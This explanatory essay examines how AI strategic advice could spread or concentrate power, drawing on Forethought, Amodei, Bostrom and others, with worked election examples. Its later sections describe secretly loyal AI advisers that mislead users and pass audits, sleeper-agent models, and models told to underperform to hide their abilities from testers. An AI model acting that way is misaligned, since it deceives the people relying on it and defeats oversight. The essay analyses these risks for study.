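# AI Strategic Advice and the Concentration of Power

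## What AI strategic advice is and how it could shift power

Strategic advice is guidance on which goals to pursue and which actions to take when others are acting alongside or against you. Governments, armies, companies and political parties have traditionally got it from ministers, general staffs, intelligence services and consultants. They can now get some of it from large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. These models can estimate how likely an event is, draft a campaign plan, or answer as a rival might. Some of the people who build frontier models, the most capable at a given time, expect later ones to advise better than any human staff. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he wrote as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the extreme case a "virtual Bismarck".

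If advice of that quality existed, it would matter a good deal who had it. Power concentration means a small group gaining control over decisions that others can no longer check. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much help models give to users who want to shift power, cites a definition by Stead and Hobbs of the extreme form, in which the group gains power (acquisition), other people lose it (disempowerment), and the change becomes hard to reverse (entrenchment). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) leaves open who will be able to consult superintelligent advisers, meaning AI systems far beyond human ability. It might be only the leaders of AI companies, only influential people within one country, or nearly everybody if the best models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

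### The parts of strategic advice

Strategy has many definitions, and *Making Strategy Better* (2023), a handbook for officers and officials from Britain's Royal College of Defence Studies, quotes several. In one, the historian Lawrence Freedman says a good strategist gets a better result than "the starting balance of power would suggest". In an interview for Prospect magazine's *The art of creating power*, Freedman distinguished strategy from long-term planning because a strategist deals with "other wilful human beings". A party planning a campaign, unlike an engineer planning a bridge, faces opponents who read its leaflets and change their own plans.

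In a hypothetical election, a small party has six paid staff and a few hundred volunteers. The governing party has ministries, a large polling budget and the right to choose the date of the vote. Both parties ask an AI model for advice.

The work starts with assessing the present situation. The small party can give the model published polls, council minutes, donation records and local news, and ask which districts are angriest about rents. The governing party can do the same and add private information, meaning facts that one side of a contest knows and the other doesn't, such as its own unpublished polls and its plan to announce a rent subsidy in the spring. Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects in *Design sketches* (2026) that cheap automated analysis of public sources would help the rest of society catch up with large organisations and intelligence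 agencies, but concedes that people with privileged information would still have a big advantage.

Forecasting uses that picture to estimate how likely different outcomes are. The small party wants to know its chance of winning each district at different levels of turnout. The governing party wants to know whether voters will still remember the subsidy if the vote is in the autumn.

Then somebody has to come up with options, including different goals. The small party could concentrate its volunteers, spread them out, agree with another small party not to stand in the same districts, or give up on seats and try to frighten the government into adopting its rent policy. The government could call the vote early, or adopt the rent policy and take away the small party's best issue. Six people who have run the same campaign three times will probably think of that campaign first, so a long list of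 options from a model may help them even when most of the options are bad.

Simulating rivals' replies is the part that makes the advice strategic, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the small party usually spreads its volunteers over ten districts and has a 15% chance in each, which comes to 1.5 seats on average. The model proposes putting everybody into three districts, where the chance would rise to 70%, or 2.1 seats. That looks better until someone asks what the governing party would do. If it notices, it can pour money into those three districts and cut the small party's chance there to 20%, or 0.6 seats. It can't afford to do that in ten districts at once, so against a spread campaign its money only brings the chance down to 14%, or 1.4 seats. Write *q* for the probability that the governing party notices and replies. Then:

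- concentrating gives 2.1 − 1.5*q* seats on average;
- spreading gives 1.5 − 0.1*q* seats on average.

Concentrating is the better choice only while *q* is below about 0.43. An adviser who ignored the reply when forecasting each plan's result would always recommend concentrating. To estimate *q*, a human team might hold a wargame, a structured simulation in which players make decisions for opposing sides. Models can play those sides too, and one tool that Forethought sketches would run hundreds of such simulations for a single question.

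The last part is revising the plan. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, Freedman cited Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is essential. He said that working through the possibilities beforehand helps people recognise when things have turned out differently, whereas people who stick to a plan regardless get into trouble. If a minister resigns ten days before the vote, for example, the governing party has less attention to spare for three obscure districts, and *q* falls. A staff of six would not have had time to redo the analysis on their own, but with a model they can redo it overnight. The governing party can too, though it may need longer to get its ministers to agree on the result.

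An actor's planning capability is how well it can foresee outcomes, compare courses of action and anticipate rivals, with whatever help it has. It is a property of the actor together with its staff, data and AI model, not of the model alone.

### Why advice bears on power

If Freedman is right that good strategy gets more out of a situation than the starting resources suggest, then strategic advice is a source of power, though how large a source is disputed. For most of history, it has been awkward to use because it had to come from people. Staffs, intelligence services and consultants cost money, and their members can reveal secrets or refuse to help.

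Francis Bacon's early seventeenth-century essay *Of Counsel* lists three inconveniences for a prince who takes advice. His affairs become less secret, his authority seems weaker, and his counsellors may advise for their own good instead of his. Bacon, himself a royal counsellor, suggested that a prince tell each adviser only part of the business, or confide in very few people, as Henry VII did when he confided only in Morton and Fox. The prince should hide his own inclination, because counsellors who detect it will tell him what he wants to hear. He should also read, since "books will speak plain, when counsellors blanch". Bacon added that counsellors watch one another, so word of a self-interested adviser commonly reaches the king.

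The inconveniences that Bacon saw for the king can protect everyone else. A leak warns opponents. A ruler who needs his council's support must have reasons he can state in front of it, and an adviser with a conscience or other loyalties can refuse to draft the plan. This check is unreliable, and many advisers have flattered or helped tyrants.

The people who carry out orders are a broader check on power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and they describe human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check throughout history. Amodei makes the same observation about present-day autocracies. Supporters also expect rewards, and a leader known for withholding them will have trouble finding new supporters.

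These two checks are distinct. A model that only gives advice reduces the need for human advisers but not for soldiers and clerks. The small party still needs volunteers to knock on doors, and a president who wants to cancel an election still needs officials to cancel it. The most alarming scenarios in the coup literature depend on AI systems replacing those people as well, which goes far beyond advice. Still, advice can indirectly weaken the broader check. When a ruler plans with a model instead of a staff, fewer people learn of the plan early enough to object. Davidson and his co-authors also imagine a head of state asking an AI adviser how to do without soldiers by getting personally loyal AI systems into the armed forces.

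A model also differs from human staff in price and in how quickly its owner can get more of it. On a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Hadshar said that money converts poorly into human labour. People have particular skills and object to particular tasks, and organisations stop gaining from extra staff beyond a certain size. Adding copies of an AI system takes only more money and computing power. The small party in the example can therefore get analysis that it could never have hired anyone to do, and the governing party can add the equivalent of several hundred analysts the same day.

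AI advice also offers leaders discretion. Bacon retells the myth in which Jupiter swallows Metis, whose name Bacon takes to mean counsel, and gives birth to Pallas from his own head. He reads it as a lesson for kings who want their decisions to look like their own work. A leader who consults an AI model in private has no human adviser whose role needs to be hidden.

Neither the discretion nor the obedience is complete, however. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what users ask, which is one reason an actor with something to hide might prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines. Developers can also train models to refuse some requests. In its January 2026 guidance for Claude models, Anthropic describes the need for many people's cooperation as "a natural check" on illegitimate power. It asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that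 power grabs have required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic makes the request. This describes what the company wants, and testing is needed to find out whether the models behave that way. The guidance also accepts that people often seek legitimate advantage in normal political and economic life, so it would allow Claude to help either party plan its election campaign and to give most other strategic advice.

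### Better planning, equal access and equal power

Much of the disagreement about AI advice comes from conflating different kinds of equality. An actor's absolute planning capability is how well it plans, and its relative planning capability is how well it plans compared with its rivals. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that concentration of power might not be a worry at all if AI let everyone do far more, but she worries because she expects the rich to get much more out of it than others. In the election example, if only the small party has the model, it concentrates its volunteers without the governing party noticing and wins 2.1 seats on average instead of its usual 1.5. If both parties have the model, the small party expects the governing party to notice, so it keeps its volunteers spread over ten districts and wins 1.4 seats. Both parties plan better than they did without the model, but the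 small one is slightly worse off. The result would differ with other numbers, and the small party would have kept its gain if the governing party had lacked the money to respond. A general rise in planning capability therefore doesn't determine who benefits.

Access to the same model also doesn't guarantee the same capability. Even if both parties subscribe to the same service, the governing party may pay for a thousand simulated campaigns where the small one can pay for ten. This money buys inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, rather than when developers train it. Forethought raises the possibility that the rich will get richer if results keep improving as this spending grows. The governing party may also have permission to use functions that the developer withholds from the public. An access gap is the difference, in quality, quantity or permissions, between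 the AI capability one actor can use and what its rival can use. The most extreme form is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest capabilities.

Parties with equal access to AI advice would still differ in private information and in whether anyone on their staff can tell a good answer from a bad one. But equal access could narrow the gap between them, because a party of amateurs might get more uplift (improvement in performance from using a model) than a party that already employs professionals.

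Finally, two sides that plan equally well may still have very unequal power, because strategy, as Freedman defines it, improves on a starting balance. The governing party, for example, still sets the date of the vote and writes the budget. The company that supplies the model is also a third party to the contest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of persuasion, raises the possibility that when both sides of a contest use the most capable systems, power flows to whoever builds and controls those systems, even if users have perfectly equal access. This is speculation, not something the study measured, and it concerns persuasion, but it carries over fairly naturally to two parties that depend on one supplier for their plans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically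 safe, because a great deal depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers to account.

There are four main views on how AI advice would affect the distribution of power. The hopeful view is that wide access to capable models would spread power among competing groups. The opposing view is that a few actors would keep the advantage even if many others had good advice. A narrower claim is that better plans would change little, because poor planning is seldom what limits power. Others fear that advising everyone would destabilise the rivalry between them, whoever came out ahead.

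## The case that wide access would spread power

The hopeful view is older than the language models that now give advice. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released largely through a later court case between the two men. In December 2015 they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Its founding statement called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a more careful version from the organisation's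 website, which ended "as is possible safely".

Scott Alexander disliked the plan, but his Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with Musk and Altman about it. Musk said that people disagreed over whether to want many AIs or only a few, and that "probably many is good". Levy asked whether giving everyone AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected a great many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid that a single dominant AI would go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands, with nothing else strong enough to counter it. Musk answered that the best defense was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have a superpower that others lacked, a reply Nick Bostrom quotes in *Strategic Implications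 of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

When Altman interviewed him for *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), Musk also argued that even a well-meaning company is a danger if it has the only very powerful AI, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it. A thief would gain much less if everybody already had something comparable. Musk was still making the case in 2023, while promoting his own AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him warning against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

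Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a 2024 essay defending his company's release of open-weight models. He wrote that this would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In an August 2026 essay, he focused more on whom the models serve than on who owns them. He wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so if they lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Meta has a commercial motive for saying so, since it has struggled to keep up with those laboratories, but he may still be right. A developer designing a planning tool for a ministry will probably assume that users have a ministry's databases and staff, so a volunteer in a small party may get little out of it even if she can afford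 it.

Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg were talking about AI in general. Applying their argument to strategic advice requires explaining how giving many people access to such advice would stop someone from taking control.

### How widely shared advice could limit power

Price is part of the explanation. Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan but thought it strange to worry that AI would make the rich richer, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Google gives away its search engine, Windows comes with the computer, and other people have built free competitors to both. Bostrom agrees that free AI software could have some equalising effect, provided people need it and have the hardware and skill to use it. He adds that open-source software may do more for technically sophisticated users than commercial software does. A party with six staff may therefore get more from a cheap subscription than from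 a free model that none of them can install.

Advice can also help people foresee a scheme and block it. In its 2025 report on coups, Forethought argues that if everyone had the AI capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Suppose the governing party in the election example wants to make itself hard to remove. It introduces one bill that moves the election commission's budget into a ministry, another that shortens the period for registering voters, and a third that lets the ministry postpone a district's vote on safety grounds. Each bill looks routine on its own. Someone in the opposition gives all three to a model and asks how a government that wanted to stay in power could use them together. If the model's answer shows how the bills fit together, the opposition can go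 to court over the first before the third passes. The analysis helps only if the bills are public, the warning comes early enough and a court is willing to act.

It also matters whether the people watching the government use different models. Suppose ten groups, such as parties, newspapers and unions, are watching, and each has a 5% chance of spotting the scheme unaided. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If advice from ten unrelated models raises each group's chance to 20%, the probability rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the governing party may well decide not to try. But if all ten groups rely entirely on the same model, they will all spot the scheme or all miss it, so the probability is only 20%, lower than the 40% they would have without any model.

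Gary Gensler, then the chief American securities regulator, had a similar fear about investors. Fortune reported that he warned AI "could encourage monocultures" if everyone consults the same source and then makes similar decisions. Bostrom points out that openness may make such uniformity more likely, because laboratories will reuse the same code instead of writing their own.

The other part of the explanation is common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In its 2026 design sketches, Forethought argues that if lots of people have access to similar analyses, it becomes much harder to manipulate narratives or exploit private information. For example, the leaders of five small parties might each privately suspect the three bills, but not want to be alone in calling them a power grab. If a public tool gives the same analysis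 to anyone who asks about the bills, each leader can assume that the other four have read it and that they assume the same about her. Objecting is then less risky, because she can expect others to join her.

The same process can spread a falsehood, however. Coups often succeed by creating the impression that they have already succeeded, which discourages resistance. Forethought's coup report includes a scenario in which most of an army relies on one AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all military personnel at once that the coup has broad support. Every officer believes this and can guess that the others do too, so nobody resists. Common knowledge protects people only if they can check what they all believe. Several independently built advisers that agreed with one another would provide a check, and they would also be less likely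 to all overlook the same scheme.

### Forethought's three designs

The 2026 sketches describe tools that would make such analysis routine. Forethought calls the simplest one ambient superforecasting, after the superforecasters whose predictions have proved unusually accurate. A user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and the system turns it into several precise questions that could later be marked right or wrong. For each one, a model trained for forecasting looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other relevant information, which may include the user's private data, and gives a probability. The system then explains the answer and how the precise questions might differ from what the user had in mind. Once the outcomes are known, developers can score the forecasts and train the system on the results. Forethought thinks that a good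 enough version could become almost mandatory to consult, but concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

With the second tool, scenario planning on tap, a user describes a situation and a possible action. The small party might ask whether an electoral pact with another small party would survive the announcement of a rent subsidy. The system prompts the user for missing details, or treats them as variables to explore, and identifies the main actors. It then simulates what happens next, as in a role-playing game, with simulated actors deciding what to do and a "game master" judging the effects. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how likely each outcome looked and where a small change could have changed the result.

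A scenario planner is harder to check than a forecaster. Nobody can find out whether a scenario about 2030 was informative until 2030, and a systematic bias in the game master would distort everything that follows. Developers could try the system on historical situations or compare it with expert judgement, but Forethought doesn't think these tests fully settle whether a simulation has captured how events unfold or has only produced a coherent story. A simulation might still prompt people to consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed.

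The third tool, automated OSINT (open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information), would analyse current events. A reader could click on a minister's announcement and get about a page on the minister's likely incentives and what the announcement implies. The system would compare each news story with a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations. Forethought wants it to be obvious to everyone when somebody does something self-serving, so this tool would contribute most directly to common knowledge. But politicians who expect such scrutiny have more reason to be selective about what they reveal. A system can also generate plausible theories about someone's motives much more easily than it can find the right one, and readers may trust it too much. Forethought says it isn't confident, but its best guess is that the tool would still be beneficial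 because there is enough room to make better use of public information.

Forethought believes that all three tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. It also warns that they could empower "unsavoury actors as much as or more than society at large". They could help someone plan, possibly illegally, to benefit themselves and harm everyone else. People who can afford the most inference compute could also use their better foresight to outmanoeuvre or manipulate the rest. Forethought expects the overall effect to be positive but describes this as a judgement call worth revisiting.

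Less encouragingly for the hopeful view, Forethought expects the main users at first to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may demand a lot of the user's time and a large computing budget. Consumers may follow once the tools are good and cheap. Until then, the public would benefit mostly indirectly, for example through forecasts in a search engine or news articles that draw on automated analysis. So there could be a period in which the governing party can use a scenario planner while the small party relies on published forecasts and news. The harm would depend on how long this period lasts and what the governing party makes permanent during it.

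### The rule that strategy should be shared

In their 2025 coup report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose preventing that situation by setting different levels of access for different capabilities, depending on how dangerous each would be if many people had it and how dangerous if only a few did.

| AI capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
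| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees of the AI project and its auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public if possible, otherwise many independent overseers |

They would restrict strategy less than the rest, although they don't claim to know how much better than humans AI could become at it. In an appendix, they consider what one actor might do with exclusive access to superhuman strategic skill. It could win elections by landslides, work out which deals and alliances would build support for a hidden agenda, or plan to seize power by other means, including military ones. If everybody had the same skill, the authors think that catastrophic consequences would be unlikely and that most of these capabilities would benefit society. They therefore recommend publication wherever possible.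 Sharing would do little harm if AI turns out to be only slightly better than human strategists, and it would prevent one group from having sole access if AI turns out to be far better. This reasoning depends on strategic skill being fairly safe when many people have it, and people who expect well-advised rivals to fight more would disagree that it is.

Some strategy capabilities might be too disruptive to release publicly. In that case, the authors propose giving them to many independent people whom society already trusts to watch the powerful. These people would have the same access as the head of state and the AI project's executives. They would include the project's board and many of its employees, auditors and regulators, officials and legislators from several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists, civil society groups and academics. If even these people can't have the capability,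 they should at least be able to read the logs of how others use it. Sharing a capability this way might let enough people match a president's planning to catch a coup, but it wouldn't help the small party's volunteers with their campaign, as publication could.

The report warns that withholding a capability from everybody works only if nobody can get round the restrictions. An executive who got round them would become the sole user, which is the worst case. It recommends extra rules if few people have access to a model, or if a few control most of the inference compute it needs to perform at its best. It also recommends that AI systems obey the law and, if possible, follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution they work in, and that defensive questions, such as how to make a coup less likely, get priority.

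The report recommends all this but describes it as unlikely to happen by default. Elsewhere, it predicts that developers will probably keep superhuman strategic planning from the public for a long time.

### The danger of arming the reckless

Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay opens with a parable set in the 1920s. A group of elites fears that one nation will corner the world's uranium and rule with atomic bombs. Their physicists find a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, though a small mistake in building it will blow up a hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household so that nobody can monopolise the weapon, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Alexander objected that open AI research lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed", because a careful developer who wants to spend years on testing will lose to a careless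 one who downloads the same work and runs it at once.

He conceded that this depends on how AI develops. If it improves slowly and people can control it, there will be many roughly equal AIs, and the important question will be who controls them. He thought OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month. That would leave no time for different people's AIs to balance each other. He also thought that a company taking over the world would be a much smaller disaster than human extinction.

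OpenAI's founders accepted part of this. In January 2016, one of them, Ilya Sutskever, considered the same scenario in an email to Musk and Altman. He warned that publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI (Willison, 2024). He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the results. OpenAI (2024) revealed Musk's reply, "Yup", when the two sides fell out. The company now describes its mission in terms of broad access to its tools, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people use.

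Bostrom accepted Musk's main point, that openness makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he thought openness would also make the race between developers closer. If making a system safe takes six months of work after everything else is finished, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely one of them is not to stop.

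He was also unsure whom openness would favour. If everyone has the same algorithms, the deciding factor is likely to be computing power, which is easier to buy than a breakthrough, so influence would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. But the last step to very advanced AI might be a single clever idea. With openness, a small group could get there first by adding that idea to published work, whereas without it the group would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself, which would strongly favour a large laboratory.

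Bostrom also thought that many AIs might not hold each other in check, as Altman hoped they would. They might not remain under human control, and if they were copies of one design, they might all have the same flaw. He suggested that people could end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping for safety by siding with whichever coalition of stronger states seemed likely to win.

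Hibbard (2016), a supporter of openness, answered Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. On the speed of takeoff, he pointed to the computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. If those are very large, a careless individual can't do much with a downloaded design. This argument is less reassuring about careless or unscrupulous organisations, which were Sutskever's concern. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers also disagreed among themselves, but called the fear of concentrated power justified.

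Zuckerberg's reply in 2024 also relied on computing power. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his claim that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. Altman's answer about Dr. Evil was different because it counted on good people outnumbering bad ones, not on large institutions having more computing power than small ones. Zuckerberg's argument is reassuring if the bad actor is a criminal gang. But it also implies that a government would win if it were the bad actor, and people who worry about power concentration usually have powerful institutions in mind.

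The objection about recklessness is weaker than it looks when applied to strategic advice. Alexander was worried about publishing the means of building a dangerous AI. A company can let hundreds of millions of people ask its model for advice without publishing those means, and Forethought's judgement that strategy is fairly safe to share covers this kind of access too. But people who get their advice this way depend on the company. They can avoid that by running an open-weight model themselves, but how well they can plan then depends on how far such models lag behind the best. Zuckerberg has said, according to Fortune, that it may not be safe to release models openly after a significant change in AI capabilities. If Meta stopped releasing them for that reason, the public would lose its independent access just when the advice had become much more valuable.

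## The case that a few would keep the advantage

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, each of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to think ten times as fast as the rest of the world. The country represents a vast number of copies of an AI model running in a datacentre, so whoever controls the datacentre can put all of them to work. He thinks AI this capable could be one or two years away, but that it could also take considerably longer.

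Amodei describes four ways in which the owner could use these copies to seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. He calls the strategic adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany in the nineteenth century through well-chosen wars and alliances. It would work out how best to use the other three, and would probably find methods that he hasn't thought of. If one country's military had all the copies and other countries had nothing similar, he expects it to outsmart them as thoroughly as in "a war between humans and mice". But humans would win that war partly because they have traps and poison, and much of what is frightening in his scenario likewise comes from the drones and surveillance that the adviser directs.

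Amodei worries most about actors who have excellent access to AI, already hold a lot of political power, or have a history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI come next. Their safeguards normally stop a government from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards. He is less worried about other autocracies with large datacentres, which could seize the machines and run models on them but couldn't build better models. AI companies come last. They have the models, datacentres and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

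Altman hoped that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor. Amodei agrees that countermeasures are possible, such as drones to fight drones and better defences against hacking, but only for people whose AI is about as powerful as the attacker's. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would make up for weaker AI. A very powerful system might locate nuclear submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear threat made sense.

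Even a lasting balance wouldn't reassure him, because if several powers had equally good AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This is his best point against the hopeful view, because countries can keep each other in check while a few people hold all the power inside each one. Suppose the governing party in the election example gets its advice from a national AI project, and the neighboring government has an equally good one. Neither government can surprise the other, but the small party now faces a much better-advised opponent at home.

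His remedies would give some countries more AI in order to keep it from others. He wants to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, and to make the United States and its democratic allies strong enough in AI to contain autocracies. Both policies would suit Anthropic, which supplies American defence and intelligence agencies and competes with Chinese developers. He regards mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own citizens as entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw a line for strategic advice, since democracies have good reasons to want it, so he asks for extreme care and close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a September 2026 interview in which he told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company.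 He suggested that several elected governments might oversee it jointly.

### How a small lead could grow

Amodei fears a permanent winner because AI could help build its successor. If the leader's model does better research than anyone else's, the leader's next model may be even further ahead, and so on. Rivals would then find it very difficult to catch up.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead can also become more important without getting any longer. Suppose one developer is always three months behind another. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If AI-run research makes it double every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead around the time AI matches human researchers would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its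 competitors'. Police forces and armies might then depend on that company to protect them from its own AI.

A technical lead doesn't establish how much better the leader's strategic advice would be. An adviser that is eight times as capable on some technical measure might find a campaign plan that nobody else could think of, or it might estimate the small party's chance of winning a district at 71% instead of 70%.

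Some insiders think the feedback has begun. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, gave lectures in November that are introduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. But Amodei also wrote that this was starting to happen "across the industry". If all the companies speed up together, the gap in capability may widen as in Cotra's argument, but none of them has yet gained the runaway lead that Amodei fears.

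### How access could narrow to a few people

The most detailed argument about exclusive access comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in Forethought's 2025 coup report. They assume AI far beyond what existed when they wrote, with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, so one project could put far more work into strategic planning than the whole world does now. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar whether such fears require extreme assumptions about the speed of progress. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a single dominant project would make the danger much greater, but they consider it serious even if several companies stay level.

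The report first argues that the number of developers is likely to fall. It cites an estimate that by the start of 2027 the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars, which few organisations can afford. A frontier model is also expensive to build but cheap to supply to each extra customer, and industries with those costs tend towards monopoly. Governments might merge the remaining projects for security, and a US congressional commission has already called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A leading developer could try to keep its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

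These few developers would release their best models late. Companies already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and the election is in May, a governing party with friends at the company could plan its whole campaign with a model that the small party can't use yet. On this view, delays will probably grow as models become more dangerous, and a few months would matter more if progress had sped up.

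Some capabilities, including superhuman strategic planning, might stay private for much longer. Many employees of AI companies can now use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. The authors expect companies to limit this access too. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access for herself, arguing that it makes her more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. A head of state could demand it for national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Restrictions that developers introduce for good reasons could therefore widen the access gap.

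Finally, automation would remove the main reason for giving other people access to the most powerful models. AI researchers need these models to do their jobs. Once AI does those jobs, a company's leaders could run the whole project without them, and nobody else would need to know how good the latest model was. If the model was loyal to the leaders, they could also hide its abilities from outside testers by telling it to do badly on purpose.

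The authors think this kind of access could also help someone dismantle a democracy in more familiar ways than with robot soldiers, for example by finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. This is the part of their argument that depends most directly on strategic advice. The governing party could ask its AI for a set of bills that would look harmless to anyone whose models were a year older.

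Some steps in the argument are more speculative than others. In 2025, AI companies already normally used models internally before release and gave employees broad access to them. The claims that executives will exempt themselves from restrictions and that AI will replace nearly all of a company's researchers are predictions. The argument also doesn't need every step. For example, if a government merged all the projects into one, exclusive access could follow even if training were cheap.

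### When rivals depend on one adviser

A few people could also keep the advantage when everyone has the same adviser, if they control what it tells the others. In one Forethought scenario, plotters hack an army's AI adviser so that it misleads the army into accepting a coup. The people who built the adviser wouldn't need to hack it to do the same.

Forethought calls an AI system secretly loyal if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for someone else. The person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company. She could tell the company's internal AI systems, which by then do the work of its engineers, to build a hidden loyalty to her into the next generation. That generation would build the same loyalty into the one after it, and eventually the army would buy one of their successors. The army might test the system carefully, but several generations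 of disloyal systems would already have worked on getting it through such tests.

A secretly loyal adviser could give the executive its best work and everyone else something worse, so an army with formally equal access would still have worse advice. It could also mislead her opponents, and this might take only one wrong estimate. In the election example, the small party should concentrate its volunteers only if the probability *q* that the governing party notices and replies is below about 0.43. Suppose *q* is really 0.8, but the adviser puts it at 0.2. The small party then expects 1.8 seats on average from concentrating and 1.48 from spreading, so it concentrates. With *q* at 0.8, concentrating actually gives it 0.9 seats on average, while spreading would have given it 1.42. If the governing party does reply, the small party can't tell whether the adviser deceived it, because even if 0.2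 were an honest and accurate estimate, the governing party would reply one time in five.

An executive could not easily do this with the models of 2025. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, but the coup report described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover. The report also said it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without any colleagues noticing, but that this would become easier as AI takes over the colleagues' work. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors might have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data.

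The authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems, including military ones, from several independent providers. This would make the army scenario harder to carry out, because plotters would have to corrupt several advisers at once and executives at competing companies are unlikely to be in the same plot.

Whether it is enough depends on how good the other providers are. Suppose a general has no idea how to answer a yes-or-no question and asks three advisers. The best is right 90% of the time when it is honest, the other two are each right 70% of the time, and all three err independently. The best adviser answers yes and the other two answer no. If the general is sure that all three are honest, she should go with yes, which has a 62% chance of being correct. But if she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the best adviser is lying about this question, she should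 side with the two weaker advisers and go with no.

If the two weaker advisers are right only 60% of the time, the general should keep following the best one until she thinks the chance of a lie is above about 23%. The further the other providers fall behind, the more the leading provider can lie and still be followed. The remedy therefore works best while several developers have similar capabilities, and if the exclusive-access argument is right, that won't last. Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level, but says that this is hard to arrange and that a tight race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe.

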